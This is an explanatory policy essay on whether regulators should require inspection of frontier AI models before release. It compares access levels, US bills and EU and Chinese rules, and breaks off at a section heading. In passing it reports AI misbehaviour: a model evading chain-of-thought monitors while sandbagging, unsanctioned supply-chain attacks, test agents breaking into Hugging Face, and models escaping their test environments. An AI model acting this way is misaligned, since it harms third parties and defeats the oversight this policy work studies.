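# Should regulators require inspection or demonstration of AI models before release?

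## What regulators can ask to see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI models and largely decide for themselves when to release them outside the company. Governments that want to form their own view of a model before release rely mostly on what the developer writes and the tests it runs. They could ask for much more. The question is whether the law should require developers to open their models to inspection, or show them working, before release.

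Four terms in this debate are easily confused. Documentation is what a developer writes about its model for regulators or the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. In a demonstration, a regulator watches the system perform tasks chosen by the developer, the regulator or both. In an inspection, an outsider examines the model, its records, the staff or the premises, beyond what the developer chooses to publish. One test can involve all four. For example, a developer might run a mock cyberattack, write up the result, repeat the test with officials in the room, and then hand over the logs and the model for someone else to check.

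### How a model reaches release

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data, then improves it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often keep a version without that part, called a helpful-only model, because refusals make it harder to measure what the model could do. Many current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

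Regulators can also ask to see the developer's own tests, such as those OpenAI reports for its latest flagship model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company compares each model with danger thresholds that it has set for itself. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI concluded that Astra is its first model to reach that level. It had already begun using Astra inside the company, which is known as internal deployment, at first under restrictions.

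Besides refusal training, the developer builds safeguards around the model, including classifiers, smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs, and monitors that can interrupt a dangerous session. For Astra, OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report, an internal advisory group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership decided that the protections were good enough. OpenAI had also said beforehand that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities. It published the system card, its detailed public account, on the day of the launch.

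### From documents to premises

A regulator might want to know whether such a model can break into a company network unaided and whether its safeguards prevent this.

At a minimum, regulators can ask for documents. Astra's system card comes fairly close to answering yes to the first half of the question. Besides the Critical rating, OpenAI reports that Irregular, a private security firm, tested the model on 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the same totals, which is some confirmation, though Irregular did the work together with OpenAI. The public text only summarizes the safeguards, because OpenAI withholds details that might help attackers.

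A regulator could ask for the full report and more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information a developer might hand over into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which the model will run (its standing instructions and tools), internal test results, and safety measures. All of this comes from the developer, so the regulator has to trust that the tests ran as described, that no unfavourable results are missing, and that the version tested is the version on sale. Developers can also make honest mistakes. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health-advice scores nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the test.

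A demonstration that the developer designs and runs goes a step further. One of OpenAI's own laboratory experiments resembles what officials might watch. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and the goal of breaking in, but no advice. After 29 hours the model had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. An official who watched only the first attack would have seen a genuine one, but on a browser with fewer protections than the one people use.

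If a model breaks into a network during a demonstration, the regulator learns that it can do so under those conditions. If the developer switches the safeguards on, types in a harmful request and gets a refusal, the regulator learns only that the safeguards stopped that request in that wording. The regulator still has to trust the developer about who picked the task, how many earlier attempts failed and what the settings were.

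A regulator can take over the choice of task more easily than any other part of a demonstration. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a suitable task, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. A regulator could bring a similar task to a developer's office and ask to watch the model attempt it. The developer could no longer pick a flattering problem, but it would still operate the machine, and the regulator would probably see only a run or two.

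One or two runs can miss what a model is able to do. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step network takeover exercise, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If three in ten is the true rate, an official who watched one attempt would probably not see a takeover, and one who watched three would still have about a one in three chance of never seeing one.

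To run the test ten times, or a thousand, the regulator needs test access, which means using the model itself without the developer at the controls. In its basic form this is black-box access: sending inputs and reading outputs, with no view of what happens between. Charnock and colleagues put five concrete things under it:

- use of the model before release;
- checkpoints, which are saved versions from different points in training;
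- the helpful-only model;
- the raw chain of thought;
- a switch that turns the safety classifiers on and off.

Being able to switch the classifiers off matters because regulators need to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. Testers measure capability with the classifiers off, as UK AISI did in a July 2026 cyber test that included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. They test the safeguards by trying to get around the classifiers while they are on. UK AISI's Mythos result measures only capability, and the institute notes that its test network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result supports conclusions only about attacks on small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access.

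Testing of this kind can also reveal behaviour that a system card gives no reason to expect. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. About three weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both statements may be true, since the tests differ, but a regulator with only the card would have seen only the reassuring one. Even a regulator with its own test results has to trust that its testers drew out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. If they did not, the test may miss a dangerous ability, which is called a false negative.

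Access to internals is meant to shrink that risk. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to alter them. Testers may fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. They may also control how it picks each next word, and see the probabilities it gives to the alternatives, some of its activations (the values computed inside it while it handles an input), and the safety classifiers' outputs. White-box access gives testers full use of the internals. They can read and change all the activations, and can use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. They can retrain the model towards any objective, and can remove the classifiers and test them separately. The developer can provide all of this access through a controlled interface or on its own premises, without handing over the weights.

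These definitions are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the chain of thought as grey-box, and puts fine-tuning and helpful-only models in a separate "outside-the-box" group with documents and logs. A promise of black-box access can therefore cover more or less depending on whose definitions the parties use. The definitions here follow Charnock and colleagues.

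In the network example, a tester with grey-box access could fine-tune the model to stop refusing and see whether it becomes a better attacker. White-box access offers a way to check for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Reading the model's reasoning is not always enough to catch this, since OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could evade its chain-of-thought monitors. It is less certain how much access to the internals helps in practice, because the evidence comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has had white-box access to a closed model. The regulator would now have a firmer idea of the worst the model can do and where its safeguards fail, but would know almost nothing about the company.

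Checking a company's account of its safety practices requires examining its records, staff and premises. The list by Brundage and colleagues includes logs of computing use, board minutes, approval emails, interviews with the people who run a process, and walkthroughs in which an inspector follows a piece of work from start to finish. OpenAI states that its monitors can page a human who can halt a risky internal job, and that it paused work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. An inspector could ask for the log of a page, talk to whoever answered it, and check whether the pauses happened. On the same visit, the inspector might also find out whether the advisory group had seen the browser attack before recommending release.

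Some developers have offered to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company on an ongoing basis with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised them desks, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly committed to embedded evaluators too, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

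Even with an audit, regulators would have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of a few weeks, based largely on the company's own statements, would catch glaring gaps but not deliberate concealment. An audit that gathers direct evidence over months could expose cherry-picked results and sloppy practice in the areas it samples, but not a hidden training run or a long-running deception. Inspections that could rule those out depend on unannounced visits and tamper-evident records of all computing use, and Brundage and colleagues consider such inspections infeasible today.

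### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues argue that access has three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to work. More of one does not reliably make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find from outside even for someone who has the full training data and the model's specification. If the model declines to attack the network, it may be unable to, or its standing instructions may forbid it, and a tester who has not seen those instructions can't easily tell which. Time limits what testers can do with the model and the information. Testers with a week, as some have had, can run the tests they already have but can hardly build a new 32-step network.

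According to the paper, more access to a model can partly make up for less testing time. For example, testers who can see the model's probabilities need fewer runs to reach a reliable figure.

Charnock and colleagues then combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, intended to make the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI more specific. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code describes only as best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Each level corresponds to one of these phrases, and each higher level includes everything in the one below it.

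| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the classifier switch | Standing instructions and tools; topics left out of training; statements about internal test results; how the safety filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over word choice, probabilities, classifier verdicts | Settings used in deployment; detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
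| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box: all activations and gradients, free choice of training objective, the classifiers themselves | Detailed make-up of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes, where the decision to release depends on the result |

The paper calls the information at AL1 "minimal", though it includes the design of the filters, and describes AL2 as feasible for developers now. Its matching of the levels to the code is its own interpretation, and it accepts that others may interpret the code differently. The levels cover only the model and documents about it. AL3 would help a regulator a great deal in judging whether a model can take over a network, but it doesn't include staff interviews or walkthroughs.

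### Four positions

Disagreements about inspection are mostly about how far along this range a regulator should be able to go, and on what authority. Supporters of mandatory review want the government to examine powerful models before release and to be able to hold them back. The American AI Security Act would do something similar by tying release to the recommendations of the US National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Others would give regulators a legal right to examine a model's internals but no power to stop its release. Some prefer voluntary access, as in President Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model and no one needs a licence. Others would rely on published documents and checks after release. The draft Great American AI Act comes close to this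 position by combining published safety frameworks with outside audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

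## The case for a mandatory review before release

Supporters of mandatory review mostly accept the tests that developers and governments now agree on between themselves, but they object that a developer can decline them. When President Trump signed his executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, called it a step in the right direction but said that it "lacks real teeth". He added in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the process "can't be bureaucratic" but "shouldn't be optional".

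One argument for mandatory review is that developers know more about their models than officials do and have a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. By launch day a developer has worked with its model for months and has the helpful-only version and the full test transcripts, while officials may have little beyond the system card. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that in September 2026 ten House members from both parties told their leaders that self-reporting and companies' internal evaluations were not enough. Their main example was the July attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human authorisation. The lawmakers said OpenAI did not notice for a week, which supports outside scrutiny because it shows that developers sometimes miss problems too. The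 attack is weaker support for a review tied to release, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

The government may know more about weapons than an AI developer does. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer says that private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Testers without access to classified work on weapons will find it hard to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

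A second complaint is that companies may not keep cooperating voluntarily. Gottheimer grants that Anthropic cooperated quickly with the government over Mythos, but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". A company can also interpret its own promises. Google told the US government in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for its significant public releases. In spring 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, available to the public weeks before publishing the report. Google said it considered the model experimental, TechCrunch reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Whether Google broke its promise depends on what counts as a release, and under a voluntary scheme the company decides that. A statute would define the term, and a court could enforce the definition.

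The last part of the case is that some harm cannot be repaired. A hospital can restore its computers after a break-in, at some cost, but nobody can take back a working method for making a pathogen once the wrong person has it, or recall a model whose weights are public.

These arguments support different powers. A legal right to examine the model would be enough if the problem is that officials know too little, and replacing agreements with a statute would be enough if the problem is that companies can change their minds. Neither requires that the government be able to stop a release. The case for a release veto rests on the irreparable harms, so it depends on how often a dangerous model would do lasting damage before anyone could withdraw it.

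### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November.

The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department, other officials and the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The definition of a covered model would determine how many companies the law reaches. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggested a threshold that would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* notes that California uses a similar threshold for its safety reporting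 rules. This kind of threshold covers the large laboratories but misses a small company that cheaply adapts someone else's powerful model.

Developers would have to submit a covered model for review before its first release, and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. The second review matters because developers improve models after launch, and new tools or further training can add abilities that the first review didn't cover. If the regulations define "substantially modified" narrowly, a company could pass the review with a modest model and then turn it into a much stronger one through small changes that don't trigger another review.

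The NSA would receive access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5 describes the access as "full", which, taken literally, would mean white-box access. If the regulations required only black-box access, the NSA would have roughly the access that British and American testing bodies already get by agreement, except that developers could not refuse.

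The review would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The list omits a model's tendency to attack without being asked, although this concerns its sponsor, Gottheimer. In August 2026 he argued for mandatory rules on the ground that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations "on their own", in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Testing whether a model can break into a network doesn't show whether it tends to do so unasked. AISI's finding on Astra's unsanctioned attacks was about that tendency, and a reviewer who kept to the list might have treated it as outside the job. Gottheimer and Lawler have a separate bill for that problem, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the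 National Institute of Standards and Technology write national standards for controlling AI agents, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*.

The NSA would have 30 days and could extend the review once by another 30. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues set, and the extension would bring the total to about 42. That is respectable by current standards, but testers will have less time if the NSA must also draft its recommendations in the same period.

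After the review, the developer could generally deploy only once it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer told CBS News he wants the government "testing it and saying, 'This is OK' or 'Make these changes'". This is formally softer than a licence, but a recommendation can be anything from "block this class of request" to a demand that the company can't meet with any technique it has, which amounts to a ban. Much would depend on whether a developer could challenge a recommendation, and before whom.

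If the government does not finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. It came late in a Congress that ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Other ways to compel a review

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different design in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and give the department what it requests, which could include source code, training data and weights. A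 company that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The department would test the models and report on them but would not require them to meet any standard. The bill's ban applies only to developers that refuse testing, so one that cooperated fully could still release a model after an alarming report. The bill appears to require more than Gottheimer's on the weights and less on the release itself. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the senators may have meant the programme to gather evidence that a later Congress could use to justify a veto over releases. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse on the same day as Gottheimer's.

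Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed starting without a veto. Under his plan a standards body would test models with the developers' consent, and participation might become compulsory later. Testing methods are young, and the body's mistakes would do less damage while it spent a few years learning which tests are predictive than the mistakes of a regulator with legal force. But the United States arguably has the first stage already, since CNA lists voluntary agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Someone who shares Gottheimer's worry would value the plan for its second stage, which companies that join the first have not committed to support. A laboratory that expects to do badly can stay out until the law changes, and it has a strong incentive to argue against that change.

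In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to review frontier models from larger developers before release and to refuse government contracts to companies whose models fail. CAISI would develop the requirements, and a permanent office in the Commerce Department would enforce them. Losing contracts would hurt a company with large federal sales, but one that relies on consumer subscriptions could fail the review, release the model anyway and lose little revenue.

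The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to obey, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This is the natural alternative to a release veto, since it delays no releases and applies when there is some real evidence of harm. But it works only while the company still controls every copy of the model, and only for dangers that emerge gradually enough for officials to act.

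None of these proposals has come close to passing, though the idea predates the current alarm. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have set up a safety review office and forbidden companies to deploy risky models, but it expired with the last Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which had the best prospects of any bill on advanced models in autumn 2026, relies on published information, incident reports and independent verifiers. Its sponsor was still hoping for a committee hearing in November, and eleven companion bills that had cleared committee in July had not reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

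The November elections may change this. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, is calling for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. They also report that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is reworking the bill to add more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models. The changes they list do not include a release veto.

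### What Europe and China already require

The European Union's AI Act provides for a third-party check before sale for a narrow group of products, namely systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, sort them by sensitive traits, or infer their emotions. A developer that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may assess such a system itself. If the standards do not exist yet, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body, an assessor approved by a national authority. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator takes the place of the notified body.

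Annex VII of the Act sets out the order in which an assessor can examine a system. The assessor starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data, remotely if necessary. It can then ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. It can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and they have proved insufficient. The American bill would give the reviewer the model on the first day, whereas the European law makes access a last resort. This protects trade secrets, but the assessor must show that it can't judge the system by other means before it can examine the model.

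The assessor's decision is binding. If a system meets the requirements, it gets a certificate valid for at most four years. Otherwise, the assessor refuses the certificate with detailed reasons, and the system cannot lawfully go on sale. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer must retrain the system before reapplying. The developer can appeal the decision, and must get a new assessment if it changes the system in a way that could affect compliance. No rule takes the decision away from an assessor that is late.

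Nobody knows how this works in practice. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July moved them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The certificate also has little to do with models such as Astra, which fall under separate rules in the Act that require no approval before release.

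Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The rule does not cover systems that a company uses only internally.

In China, the company does the first round of testing itself. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee that a national standard has since built on, requires the company to compile at least 2,000 test questions. These cover 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 per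 cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions from a separate set that it ought to refuse. A third set contains harmless questions on sensitive topics, such as Chinese history or the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. This last test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

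Then officials test the service themselves, first at the provincial level and then at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company that a team from the regulator audited at its office. The company failed at first for reasons it found unclear, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt months later. By the end of 2024 the regulator had put 302 services on its public register.

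China's example shows that a government can test many models before release and hold back the ones that fail. But China's numbers would not suit the dangers Gottheimer has in mind. A model that answers 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse gives 15 answers in 300. A censor can perhaps tolerate that, but one such answer might be enough for someone building a weapon. The questions also measure refusals and the content of answers, so they reveal little about what a model could do with its safeguards removed. Another risk is that a state that can withhold a release also decides what the test is for, and a large part of China's test is for political speech. An American review would be harder to turn against political speech if Congress limited it by law to cyberattacks and weapons, and courts could enforce those limits.

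### What the veto adds and the deadline takes away

If the NSA could examine a model but not block its release, it could still tell the developer about any way it found around the safeguards. Most developers would probably fix the flaw, since they don't want an attack either. But a developer might refuse if the fix is expensive or would make the product worse, or if it disagrees with the NSA about how serious the flaw is. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have helped decide whether Astra's protections were good enough, and the developer would have had to resolve any objection before launch. The veto would also influence companies that never receive an objection, because a developer that expects a review has a reason to build safeguards earlier and answer the reviewer's questions promptly.

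A tester with access has to find out what a model can do, but a reviewer who can hold it back also has to decide how much danger is too much. It is not obvious, for instance, what a reviewer should recommend based on Mythos's takeovers of UK AISI's undefended test network. The same ability helps a hospital find the holes in its own network, so a delay also harms people, although officials will hear much less about them than about an attack by a model they approved. People who trust the tests to separate dangerous models from useful ones will want reviewers to have a veto, while those who think the tests are still too crude will believe that officials would have to use it more or less blindly.

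The 60-day deadline is Gottheimer's answer to the charge of bureaucracy. Without one, a regulator could block a company's product simply by not replying. But letting companies release a model after a missed deadline removes the veto in the cases that most need it. Reviews are most likely to overrun when a model behaves oddly and the testers need to build new tests or suspect that it is underperforming on purpose. An overloaded office would also lose its veto. If a team could handle two models at a time and each took the full 60 days, it would finish about twelve a year, and a thirteenth could be released unreviewed. The bill covers substantial modifications as well as new models, so the queue could be long, and the NSA would have to find the staff.

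A developer could also reduce the time available for review by handing over material late or in a form that is hard to use. The regulations could address this by starting the 30-day review period only when the file is complete.

The conflict between the default and the argument for having a veto is harder to fix. If some releases are too dangerous because nobody can undo them, a missed deadline is a poor reason to allow one. The European and Chinese rules instead bar release until the regulator answers, which can leave a developer guessing for months, as it did the Hangzhou company. A default that distinguished between kinds of release would fit the argument better. If a review overran, the developer could offer the model through its own servers, with the safeguards on and the ability to switch it off, but could not publish the weights until the regulator answered.

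## The case for a legal right of access without a veto

A legal right of access lets a regulator examine a model and requires the developer to cooperate, but unlike a mandatory review, it does not make release wait for approval. It suits people who think officials know too little about powerful models but doubt that officials can yet judge which ones are too dangerous to sell. A regulator that misreads a test or has too many models to examine does not delay releases. The drawback is that a developer may learn of an alarming result and release the model anyway.

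The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

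### How the European powers work

The AI Office can start by requesting information under Article 91 of the current EU AI Act, which lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

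The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office the power to test a model directly. The office must first consult a board of national representatives, and it needs one of two grounds. It may test a model to check compliance if the answers under Article 91 were not enough. It may also test one to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts, and this ground does not require it to request documents first.

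If a developer claimed that its safeguards stop a model from attacking company networks, the office could ask for the test reports behind the claim and, if they were inadequate, test the safeguards itself. If the scientific panel warned that the model could take over networks on its own, the office could go straight to testing.

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left a lot open to dispute about what a developer had to hand over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles most of it. The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, the means to inspect and change the system's state while testers use it, and every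 level of access that the company's own employees have. Charnock and colleagues would call this white-box access, and it goes further than their highest level because it can extend to the developer's machines and internal tools.

The regulation also tries to prevent compliance in name only. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a developer can't offer a connection too slow for a thousand test runs. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Uuk (2026) welcomed the logging rule because a developer that could follow the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. He also asked the Commission to state that testers could have versions of a model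 without its safeguards. The adopted regulation doesn't mention such versions, but employee-level access probably covers them where the developer's staff use them for their own tests.

Different rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to the documentation of these systems and to the data used to train and test them. The authorities can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted checks based on the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient. Annex VII similarly restricts assessors who examine a system before sale. Article 92 has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, although the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. On paper, the AI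 Office could get access to a frontier model's weights more directly than a national authority could to a recruitment tool's code.

In July 2026, amendments to the Act added inspections of premises for products but not for models. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include a developer's own chatbot. It may inspect the companies concerned remotely or on site, according to the amending text on the Future of Life Institute's website. Inspectors may also interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives an express right to enter a building or question staff about the model itself. An inspector who wanted to know whether anyone answers the alarms on a risky internal job would therefore probably have to use the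 AI Office's powers over the chatbot.

### What refusal costs

A developer that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. The higher figure applies, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

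The fine would take time, because the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Act also refers to periodic penalty payments, which in other EU laws build up for as long as a company refuses to comply. Uuk pointed out in April that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set the grounds or the maximum for them, and the adopted regulation mentions them only in its rules on limitation periods. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's American bill, a company that refused testing could not deploy its model, whereas in Europe it can keep selling until the Commission takes a further step.

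The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Under the implementing regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning evidence that looks sufficient before a full investigation.

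This comes close to a veto, except that the model goes on sale unless the Commission finds a reason to act. Gottheimer's bill would instead hold a model back until the NSA had finished or run out of time. The Act obliges developers to reduce systemic risks, so a plainly dangerous model would probably break it even if the developer had followed every other rule. Oddly, the emergency power applies only before formal proceedings open. After that, the Commission would have to use its ordinary powers to restrict or withdraw the model. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, since the public may also need protection during a long investigation, but the adopted text kept it.

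### What the Commission has done so far

So far the Commission appears only to have asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 reports that the 30-odd replies were about safety and security instead.

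Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Both companies had been filing incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give a full picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

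The Commission has made nothing public to suggest that it has yet tested a model under Article 92, but it is preparing to. According to etailment, it is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It has also invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The topics listed in its *Call for participants* are fairly basic, which suggests that it does not yet have a working method. They include what access would be appropriate, for how long, and how to settle disputes about the scope of an assessment.

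### Whether the powers reach a model before release

The EU AI Act probably doesn't give the Commission a right to test models before release. When the Commission's powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it could evaluate models before release. But Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition of that term, included in the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 92*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The right to test therefore doesn't seem to apply to a model that is still in the laboratory.

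There are also arguments that the Act covers models before release. Its preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), describes the exception more narrowly, as covering models that serve the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company that already uses an unreleased model to answer customers' emails or run its accounts would find it harder to claim the exception. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The emergency power to prevent a model "from being made available on the market" seems to apply to launches, though the phrase could equally describe stopping further sales.

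The November questions suggest that the Commission thinks it is at least allowed to ask about what happens during testing. But OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe and have duties there, and asking them about an incident is a much weaker step than demanding the weights of an unreleased model. A developer that refused that demand would have a respectable legal argument.

The Act also has a geographical gap because it applies to developers that place models on the EU market, as the version of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company could launch in the United States first, and the AI Office would have a clear right to test the model only when the company brought it to Europe. Even on the most generous reading, none of these articles requires a developer to wait while the office runs its tests.

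### An evaluation before release that cannot stop it

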